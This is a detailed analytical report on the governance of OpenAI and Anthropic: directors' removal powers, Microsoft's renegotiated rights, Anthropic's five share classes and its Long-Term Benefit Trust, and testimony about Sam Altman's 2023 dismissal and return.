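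### Removing directors and the chief executive

Only the Foundation can appoint directors. It can also remove them, but the company's charter lets shareholders do so too, by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

If each share carried one vote, shareholders other than the Foundation had 74% of the votes when the restructuring closed. To remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, they needed about 67% of all votes, or nine in ten of their own. Microsoft's 27% was too little to remove a director by itself, but the remaining shareholders had only 47% and could not do it without Microsoft.

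The Foundation would then choose the replacement and could appoint someone with the same views, so shareholders cannot use this power to take over the board. They could still use it to pressure a particular director, who may not want to lose her seat after a public campaign.

New bylaws also made it harder to dismiss the chief executive. Two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors must now agree, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. This second-hand account relies on an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

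OpenAI Group had seven directors at the restructuring and added two in July 2026. If nobody has left, eight of the nine are not employees, and six of those eight must agree to dismiss Altman. An investor who wanted to protect him would need to persuade only three of them to vote no. The Foundation's board could replace reluctant directors first, but most of its members also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

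### How Microsoft's rights changed

Microsoft renegotiated its commercial rights at the restructuring and again in April 2026.

| Right | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud services | Microsoft is the exclusive supplier | Exclusivity ends; OpenAI agrees to buy another $250 billion of services | OpenAI's products normally launch first on Microsoft's cloud, but OpenAI can sell them on any cloud |
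| Licence to OpenAI's technology | Excludes AGI | No longer excludes AGI; access to research methods ends in 2030 or when AGI is verified, if sooner | Covers models and products through 2032, but is no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Reportedly 20% of revenue from selling OpenAI's models on its cloud | Continue | End |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | Continue until AGI | Continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap |

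The October terms come from Fortune (2025) and Not For Private Gain. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* announced the April terms in nearly identical words. The Decoder repeated the 20% figure from a report by The Information. The Decoder also says the April agreement ended the licence's dependence on AGI, but Not For Private Gain had already reported that change in November 2025.

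The April agreement followed a dispute over Amazon. In February 2026, Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but did not sue, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a publication that follows the company.

On 27 February, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly stated that their contractual definition of AGI had not changed. Two months later, they agreed that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." The programmer Willison (2026) reads those words as the end of the AGI clause. On that reading, OpenAI could no longer escape its payments by reaching AGI, so Microsoft no longer had a financial reason to deny that OpenAI had reached it.

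The theory of incomplete contracts predicts that Microsoft would get something in return for giving up a right that constrained OpenAI. Microsoft got more certain income and stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales, but it also gave up its exclusive licence and accepted a limit on what OpenAI would pay it. Both companies gained, and the published terms don't show whether Microsoft's objections to the Amazon deal improved its position.

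None of the published terms lets Microsoft choose or dismiss OpenAI's chief executive. The licence may still give Microsoft leverage in a dispute over who holds the job, because Microsoft could go on using OpenAI's models through 2032 even if the two companies fell out. But OpenAI can now reach customers through other clouds, so Microsoft would have less leverage than before if it threatened to stop selling OpenAI's models.

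### New money, smaller stakes and the delayed listing

Amazon can withhold $35 billion of the $50 billion it promised in February until OpenAI meets undisclosed conditions. Amazon has more discretion if those conditions leave room for its own judgment than if they are events anyone can verify, such as a stock-market listing. It is unclear whether Nvidia and SoftBank attached conditions to their investments of $30 billion each.

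The new money reduced existing shareholders' percentage stakes. Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the February investment, and its valuation was $852 billion when it filed for a listing in June, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported. If the difference is all new money and the Foundation bought none of the new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22%. That stake would be worth about $190 billion, close to the figure of nearly $200 billion in a September report by Not For Private Gain (2026). New shares for staff would reduce the percentage further.

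The Foundation's smaller stake does not affect its right to appoint directors, but it makes it slightly easier for other shareholders to remove one. They would now need about 86% of the votes outside the Foundation, down from 90%. If SoftBank's stake is 13%, it could now join the Foundation in blocking a removal, as Microsoft can, because the remaining shareholders would have about 65% of the votes, just short of the two-thirds required.

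OpenAI could also create shares with special rights for future investors. Its charter authorises about 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a post on a company-formation firm's blog. Investors often negotiate for preferred shares that carry vetoes or a right to be paid first. OpenAI said all its shareholders owned the same type of stock after the restructuring, so the authorisation may only have left room for later deals.

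OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, but it had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). It later delayed the listing. When asked in November whether the company would be ready to list in 2027, its president, Greg Brockman, replied, "I think so" (The Standard, 2026, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027*).

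OpenAI still has to raise money privately. *The AI Landscape* (AI Central, 2026) cites an October Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to roughly $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. An investor who provided all $20 billion would own less than 2% of the company. But if OpenAI had large bills to pay and few other offers, it might still make concessions to that investor.

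Listing OpenAI on a stock exchange would not automatically end the Foundation's control, since the Foundation keeps its powers as long as it holds the Class N shares. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that those powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would continue after a listing. Investors might demand weaker rights for the Foundation before they buy, but its directors would have to agree. Shareholders might find it harder to remove a director after a listing if the charter requires the votes of two-thirds of all shares, because many small shareholders do not vote.

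### Directors who sit on both boards

The Foundation's powers protect the mission only if its directors are willing to use them against the company. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, worries that directors who also sit on the company's board will find its potential profits too attractive. Assuming nobody had left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board by September 2026.

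The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined the committee, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Both are observers on the company's board, and the California agreement entitles Kolter to all the information the directors regularly receive.

Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's requirement that the Foundation have two directors who are not on the company's board within a year (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's wording differs slightly, calling for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify.

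Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in 2026 that it had formally asked for two models to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony weakens a criticism by Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. But there may have been no pushback because the delays did the business little harm. OpenAI has not published how long they lasted or why the committee asked for them.

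The committee's members work part-time, and *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization." The attorneys general required annual training for directors with two roles, but the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

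Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. If so, the Foundation's powers may protect him from investors as well as protect the mission. Not For Private Gain similarly warned in 2025 that directors loyal mainly to the company could use the power of appointment to strengthen themselves against large shareholders such as Microsoft. Aprill's concern therefore does not depend on investors controlling the directors, who might favour profit without anyone pressing them to.

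Customers may be able to influence OpenAI more directly. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that buy from OpenAI and are listed as customers on its website. A customer may want safe and reliable products but also want new ones quickly and cheaply. The California agreement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, with no relationship that could compromise their judgment, but it lets the company's board decide who meets that standard.

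## What Anthropic's share classes and contracts give its investors

Anthropic divided its common stock into five classes for its November 2026 listing, and an investor's formal power depends more on which class it holds than on how much it invested. Amazon's shares carry no votes, so it cannot help to remove an Anthropic director. Microsoft can help to remove a director at OpenAI if enough other shareholders agree.

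### The five classes

Anthropic described the classes in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
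| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Class A and Class N shares carry the same claim on profits. If Amazon and a pension fund each held shares worth $1 billion, they would receive the same dividends, but only the pension fund could vote.

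Holders of Class A shares together have 49.9% of the votes on general matters. An investor with 20% of those shares therefore has 9.98% of the votes on these matters, and no vote on the seats that the Trust fills. The founders could outvote even an investor who held every Class A share. Anthropic can also issue more Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns buyers they generally cannot affect the result of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote."

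### When founders disagree or leave

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out that any four of the seven co-founders can decide how Founder LLC votes, because each has one vote inside it. If no majority agrees, Founder LLC must split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders. The investor with 20% of Class A would then determine 20% of the total vote, made up of its own 9.98% and a fifth of the founders' 50.1%.

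Investors therefore have much more influence when the founders disagree. If three founders supported a merger, three opposed it and the seventh abstained, the Class A holders would decide the matter, so an investor who opposed the merger would need only the abstention rather than a fourth founder's vote against it.

As founders leave, fewer people are needed to control the founders' votes. Three can decide when five remain, and two can when three remain. Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the original seven founders for 90 days. The investor with 20% of Class A would then have 20% of the general votes and could compete for the board seats that the founders used to fill.

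That competition would be slow. Once the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. If the three seats outside the Trust's majority fell into different groups, an investor could win at most one a year, and after three years of wins it would still have only three of the seven directors. The Trust's share has no expiry date.

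### What happens when Amazon or Google sells

Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon can choose who gets the votes even though it cannot use them itself.

If there were 12 billion Class A shares and Amazon sold its 1.92 billion Class N shares to one investment fund, Class A would grow to 13.92 billion shares. The fund would hold 13.8% of them, giving it 6.9% of the general votes. Class A as a whole would still have 49.9% of the general votes, so the founders would lose none, but the investor who previously held 20% of Class A would fall from 9.98% of the general votes to 8.6%.

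A partner that disliked Anthropic's leadership could sell its shares to an activist investor, but the activist could not win a vote while the founders stayed united. If Amazon sold its shares, it would also give up its share of Anthropic's future profits. Holding non-voting shares may suit Amazon and Google, since competition authorities have reviewed both companies' ties to Anthropic.

### The Trust's majority is narrower than it looks

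The Trust affects Anthropic's leadership only through the directors it chooses. An Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President," according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no power to do so in the 2026 prospectus either. Anthropic also denies in the prospectus that the trustees have any authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

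Dismissing Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would take the votes of four of the seven directors. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects three directors outright and nominates a fourth, whom the board can appoint or remove only if its nominating committee consents. Head Topics expects the founders to control that committee, so the Trust might need their agreement to fill the fourth seat with someone willing to dismiss him.

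Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on the committee that limits the Trust. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies." Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of its board, so an executive can serve on the committee.

Head Topics is a secondary source, but its account fits Anthropic's wording that the Trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove its directors. If the account is right, the Trust has three directors, the founders have three, and the seventh must be acceptable to both. If the founders were united in opposing it, the trustees could then get the chief executive dismissed only if the seventh director agreed.

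Either side can also leave the seat empty by refusing the other's candidates, and an empty seat helps whoever already runs the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that under the charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026, the chief executive broke ties on the board unless he had a conflict of interest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, presumably could not break a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied vote would not dismiss him anyway.

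Jay Kreps, who held one of the Trust's seats, resigned from the board in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. With three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders, the Trust lacked the majority it had a right to.

The trustees had already been slow to use their rights. The original plan let them elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). An automated summary on Longterm Wiki dates the end of this phase-in to November 2024. The trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. His appointment seems to have made their appointees a majority of the board, about 17 months after the trustees became entitled to one and weeks before Kreps left.

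The trustees may have found it hard to recruit people. A good candidate needs to understand AI and have no business that competes with Anthropic or buys heavily from it. loops presumes that Kreps left over a conflict of interest. But an empty board seat has the same effect on a vote whether the trustees are careful or weak.

Anthropic must also notify the trustees before certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. If a cloud partner negotiated to take over such a model, the trustees would learn of it in time to raise it with the directors they had elected, but they could not veto the deal themselves.

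### Can shareholders overrule the Trust?

When Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the Trust without the trustees' consent. It presented this as a safeguard in case the untested arrangement went wrong. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that outsiders could not tell how strong the safeguard was because Anthropic had not published the details. He argued that Anthropic had not shown that "the Trust would be able to actually do anything that stockholders don't like."

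The objection matters even if shareholders never use the power. Trustees who expected investors to abolish the Trust after a serious disagreement might avoid one by appointing directors whom investors already liked. An outsider would then see only that nobody had ever overruled the Trust.

Anthropic's older charter allowed the Trust to be changed in two ways, one of which depended on the founders' shares. The other initially required 75% of the voting power, according to Longterm Wiki, and this rose to 85% a year after the phase-in ended. At 85%, anyone with more than 15% of the votes could block a change made this way. The 75% count excluded non-voting preferred shares. If Amazon and Google held only those, they could not have voted to weaken the Trust, although investment funds with voting shares could have.

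The 85% figure repeated in press accounts may not be the current rule. The loops post found nothing in the September 2026 charter that would let shareholders override the Trust. Under that charter, the Trust's special share can become an ordinary one only if the Trust agrees and several classes of shareholders approve by a supermajority. The trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October, may contain another way to dissolve the Trust.

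The listing then created special shares for the founders and employees. On thezvi's reading, the holders of these shares can together overrule the Trust. Popular AI describes the Class E shares as giving employees a vote on specified protections, which would explain why the founders need the employees' votes. If both readings are right, people who work at Anthropic now have the power to overrule the Trust, which Stein-Perlman feared investors would use.

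Investors could still benefit indirectly from how employees vote. Employees' Class E votes carry no claim on profits, but some employees have a financial interest through Class A shares. If the trustees chose directors who wanted to hold back a profitable model for a year, these employees would lose money along with public shareholders, and some might vote to weaken the Trust for that reason. Others joined Anthropic because of its mission and might vote the other way.

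Stein-Perlman's broader doubt has not been resolved. The Trust has appointed directors, but there is no public case of it making Anthropic do something that the founders and the main investors all opposed.

### Chips and cloud contracts

Amazon and Google have more influence as suppliers than as shareholders. Anthropic's compute contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, Nscale, Lambda and SpaceXAI (xAI) total roughly $637 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, a news article that cites the prospectus. Anthropic expects to spend up to $114.5 billion with Google through 2033, and up to $120.5 billion on compute from SpaceXAI and Nvidia.

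Google's maximum is about 18% of the $637 billion, which is far from a monopoly. Resource dependence theory predicts that Anthropic will defer less to any one supplier as it adds others. But Google's share would be hard to replace quickly, because a data centre takes years to build.

Long contracts limit what a supplier can demand before they expire. If the price and delivery dates are fixed until 2033, Google cannot openly charge more in 2028 just because it dislikes a new chief executive. It may have more freedom over matters the contract leaves vague, such as who gets the newest chips first or how quickly it repairs a fault. PitchBook (2026), a firm that researches private companies, argued before the filing that investors would keep valuing Anthropic lower for supply risk unless it had a credible plan to use several vendors after 2029.

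Amazon would also hurt itself by damaging Anthropic. At the listing price of $83 a share, Amazon's 1.92 billion Anthropic shares were worth about $159 billion. A dispute that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth would cost Amazon about $16 billion, before counting lost cloud revenue. A threat to cut Anthropic off entirely is therefore hard to believe, but a threat to offer slightly less generous terms at the next renewal is more credible because carrying it out would lower the share price much less.

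### The cloud marketplaces

Customers who bought through Amazon's and Google's clouds brought in 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If that share stayed the same and the two companies persuaded those customers to move a tenth of that spending to other models, Anthropic would lose nearly 5% of its revenue. Either company could encourage the move without breaking a supply contract, by listing its own model first or paying its sales staff more for selling it.

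For every $100 a customer spends on Claude this way, the cloud company keeps about $16. If the customer buys the cloud company's own model instead, the company keeps the whole $100 but must pay to run the model, and it loses whatever Anthropic would have paid it for compute. Its choice between the two depends on those costs and on whether the customer would accept the substitute. A customer that strongly preferred Claude might buy directly from Anthropic or move to another cloud, which limits the pressure Amazon or Google can apply.

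### Staged money and convertible notes

Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, some of it in instalments that depend on milestones, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction that the investor site Augment wrote before the filing. Google has reportedly tied part of its money to milestones too. The companies have not published the conditions, so it is hard to tell whether a partner could refuse a payment at its own discretion.

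Such a refusal would have hurt Anthropic far more in its early years than it would now. thezvi calculates that when Anthropic filed, it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Amazon's entire commitment, including the part already paid, equals about a quarter of that cash. With so much money available, the board could let an instalment lapse rather than change the company's leader to get it.

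Anthropic could become dependent on investors again. When it filed its prospectus, its computing commitments came to roughly $800 billion by thezvi's count, about six times its cash. If sales disappointed, it would need new capital, and it warns in the prospectus that this could happen "sooner than expected." Investors would then have more influence because Anthropic would be short of money and bound by contracts it could not easily leave.

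Some backers lent money through convertible notes. Until a note converts, its holder is a creditor and may be able to demand repayment when the loan falls due. A company that can't repay may have to offer the holder better terms. Once the note converts, the holder owns shares and can no longer demand repayment.

Revaluing the notes and similar instruments also produced $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss in the first half of 2026, according to Kahawatungu. If a lender can convert a $1 billion note into a fixed number of shares and the share price triples, those shares are worth $3 billion, and the company records a $2 billion loss even though it has paid nobody. In thezvi's view, the notes had effectively converted by October, so whatever influence their holders had as creditors was mostly gone.

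### Selling the shares

Public investors can also sell their shares. If that lowers the share price, staff pay is worth less and Anthropic has to issue more shares to raise the same amount. At $83 a share, raising $50 billion takes about 600 million new shares, and at half that price it takes about 1.2 billion.

In an ordinary company, founders who issue many new shares risk losing control, which gives them a reason to keep investors happy. Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the general votes however many shares the company issues. If investors sold in protest, the founders would lose money and might lose staff, but they would stay in control of those votes. Such investors therefore have less influence over them than over most founders.

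The threat could matter more if Anthropic disappoints investors early. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that the company would spend its first years on the stock market asking them for patience while it burned billions of dollars.

### From investors to founders

Before the listing, investors with voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. According to loops, an earlier version of the charter required approval from either her or 61% of the directors for matters on an unpublished list. By September 2026, the charter gave her special power only over some share issues, and issuing those shares without her approval triggered protections for existing investors. After the listing, the founders' votes decide the three seats that the Trust does not fill, so Razavi or another investor can still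 serve only if the founders support them.

Anthropic reduced investors' formal power, and most of that power went to the co-founders. They hold about 1.7 billion shares. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies that there are about 17 billion shares in total and that the co-founders own about 10% of them. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their holding, which would leave them with about 2% of the company between them but still 50.1% of the general votes.

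The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports Anthropic's argument that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." Seven people share control through the LLC, whereas Elon Musk holds most of the power at SpaceX. The arrangement also makes a hostile takeover very difficult, which matters to Anthropic because it has warned about AI falling into authoritarian hands. Anthropic tells investors that it may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests.

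The founders still care about the share price, however. At $83 a share, each co-founder's holding was worth about $20 billion, and about $4 billion would remain after the promised donations. Even if they resist a shareholder who wants a quick profit, they may want Anthropic to grow quickly for their own reasons, including a belief that the mission requires it to lead. Protection from investors allows the founders to make a cautious decision, but they still have to want to make it.

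Critics of weak shareholder rights object that nobody can correct the founders if they are wrong. Most large American companies now elect every director each year, while Anthropic plans to stagger directors' terms after its founders leave. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report, Anthropic disclosed that the structure could also obstruct an unwanted merger or a shareholder attempt to remove directors, even if most investors favoured it.

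Founder control has not generally been bad for investors in technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies can most easily insist on special voting rights, so those rights may not have caused the difference. The figures also measure shareholder returns, not safety.

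Shareholders sometimes want more caution than founders do. Meta's shareholders raised concerns about children's safety at annual meetings for years, and the company resisted them. The Straits Times reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle such concerns. Anthropic's founders could defeat shareholders who asked for slower releases or more testing as easily as they could defeat those who wanted higher profits.

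The Trust is supposed to guard against founders who neglect the mission, but sceptics doubt that its members are independent or expert enough. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This prevents investors from filling the Trust with their allies, but it also means that no one can remove trustees who defer to management. Jesse Fried made a similar complaint about Ben & Jerry's guardians, telling Fortune (2026) that they "couldn't easily be removed."

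The trustees' backgrounds have also changed. In 2023 they included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher now on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. At the time of the October filing, one of the five seats was empty, and the other four were held by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Stubbs joined in October, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put the whole structure under more pressure. The Trust looks to thezvi like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

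That criticism is partly about expertise, and the trustees can hire or consult experts. Their independence is harder to judge from outside. They have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they lack the most obvious reason to favour investors. But they depend on the company for much of their information, and loops found references in the charter to a voting agreement that seems to include the Trust. That agreement, which Anthropic had also not published by early October, could restrict which directors the trustees may choose.

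## Sworn testimony on the removal and return of Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023 without consulting Microsoft, the company's largest investor. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back. Much of what outsiders know about those days comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought in 2024 against OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competing lab.

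### What the trial decided

Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose to enrich themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. On 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he planned to appeal.

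The verdict did not resolve whether Altman had deceived his directors or whether Microsoft had brought him back. It also includes no separate finding on Microsoft's conduct, because the judge had told jurors that clearing OpenAI would also clear Microsoft.

Most of the main witnesses had something at stake. Altman was a defendant, and so was Microsoft, where Satya Nadella is chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, put his stake in the company at about $7 billion (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had lost their board seats when Altman returned. All described events from about two years or more earlier.

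Emails and text messages from November 2023 do not depend on anyone's memory, but Musk's lawyers chose which ones to file as exhibits. GeekWire, a technology news site that went through more than 200 of the documents, cautions that they are a partial record selected to support his case.

### Why the directors dismissed him

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members at the time, including Altman and Brockman. The other four, who voted unanimously to dismiss Altman, were Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Toner, a researcher on AI policy, testified that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight.

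One complaint concerned the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner and McCauley testified that they had no advance notice and learned of it from screenshots on social media. Altman said the board had been discussing a chat product for months and that the release was only a "research preview" of existing technology, but he acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about it. The two sides mainly disagree about how much the lack of notice mattered.

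McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, testified that OpenAI's nonprofit had been "structured to resist pressure from investors," the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. She explained that the directors cared so much about candour because this structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed. She said the directors came to doubt what Altman told them.

According to Fortune (2024), Toner also accused Altman of lying to other directors to push her off the board after she co-published a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She said the directors were already seriously discussing whether to dismiss him at the time. Sutskever, however, said in an October 2025 deposition that he too had found the paper close to inappropriate for a director, and that he had at one point supported removing her.

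Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He said in the deposition that he had waited until most of the directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman. At the outside directors' request, he then wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He did not send it to Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear," according to Marketing AI Institute.

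Much of the memo's material came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked several of her claims with the people involved, including one about how Altman had handled the safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model. He said he had thought he knew what happened, but later realised that his knowledge was second-hand.

Altman told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and attributed the episode to misunderstandings. When Musk's lawyer suggested that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

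Murati also described pressure from an investor a year before the crisis. According to her notes from 2022, the goal people at OpenAI cited most was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman told her reaching it was important "to receive Microsoft's continued investments," and OpenAI expanded its sales team. The theory of staged funding predicts this kind of pressure, but Murati's evidence that Microsoft set the condition is what Altman told her. He might have already wanted more revenue and cited Microsoft to persuade reluctant staff. Murati described her complaints about him as "completely management related," so they do not show that the directors acted because of commercial pressure from Microsoft.

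### What the WilmerHale review found

After Altman's return, the new board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary that attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board. The firm found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors' public statement accurately described their reasons.

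The firm concluded that the board had "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal" (Fortune, 2024). The directors were therefore allowed to dismiss him or keep him, but this conclusion does not establish whether they made the right choice. Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair when Altman returned, said the old directors had acted in good faith, according to O'Brien and Hadero.

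Techlife News' *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION* (2024) reported that Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable." Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* reported that Taylor and his fellow director Larry Summers later cited the review to argue that no AI safety concern had required replacing Altman.

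The two sides' claims conflict less than they seem to. A director who learns that the chief executive has misdescribed how the company reviews its models may have no reason to think any particular model is dangerous, and still conclude that she could not find out if one were. WilmerHale's finding rules out a dispute over a dangerous product as the cause, but the directors' complaints about candour could still have been relevant to safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale dealt with the individual accusations.

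### From the dismissal to the return

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that the four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November and named Murati interim chief executive. They told her that night, which gave her less than a day to prepare.

The directors told Altman of his removal at noon California time on Friday. OpenAI immediately published a statement that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board." The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he and Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, resigned from the company within hours. Murati had phoned Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and had the right to place 20 of its employees at OpenAI, but Nadella testified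 that he had known nothing about the plan.

Many staff told Altman and Brockman that they would resign too. Scott called them a "whole horde" in an email that weekend. At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea," and at 8:25 that evening he forwarded a plan from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft would support Altman "in whatever way is needed," and Altman replied "kk."

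That same weekend, OpenAI's directors spoke to Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. The brief talks failed, apparently because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner has publicly disputed this and denied that she arranged the call. Microsoft might have been able to stop such a merger, since its 2019 agreement gave it an effective veto over any merger of OpenAI's commercial arm.

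The directors negotiated with Altman over the weekend but could not agree on who would sit on the board. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to accept a new board, but he and Nadella had told D'Angelo the proposal "doesn't work." Murati wrote that the directors had explained their reasons to her and were still convinced he should not return.

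The board then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, whom she described to Altman as "rando twitch guy." She told Altman she hoped Nadella could "help undo this." That night, Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

On Monday, OpenAI's staff were signing a letter in which they threatened to quit and join the new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. More than 750 people, nearly all of the staff, signed it within days. Murati signed first, although she had supplied much of the material against Altman. Sutskever also signed. Murati texted Scott on Monday morning that they were "close to having the board resign."

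On Tuesday, Altman discussed possible directors with Nadella, Scott and Smith. He eventually proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. OpenAI announced his return that night. Meyer (2023) reported in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that by Wednesday 22 November, Toner and McCauley had left the board and Altman faced an internal investigation. Sutskever also lost his board seat.

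### Did Microsoft bring him back?
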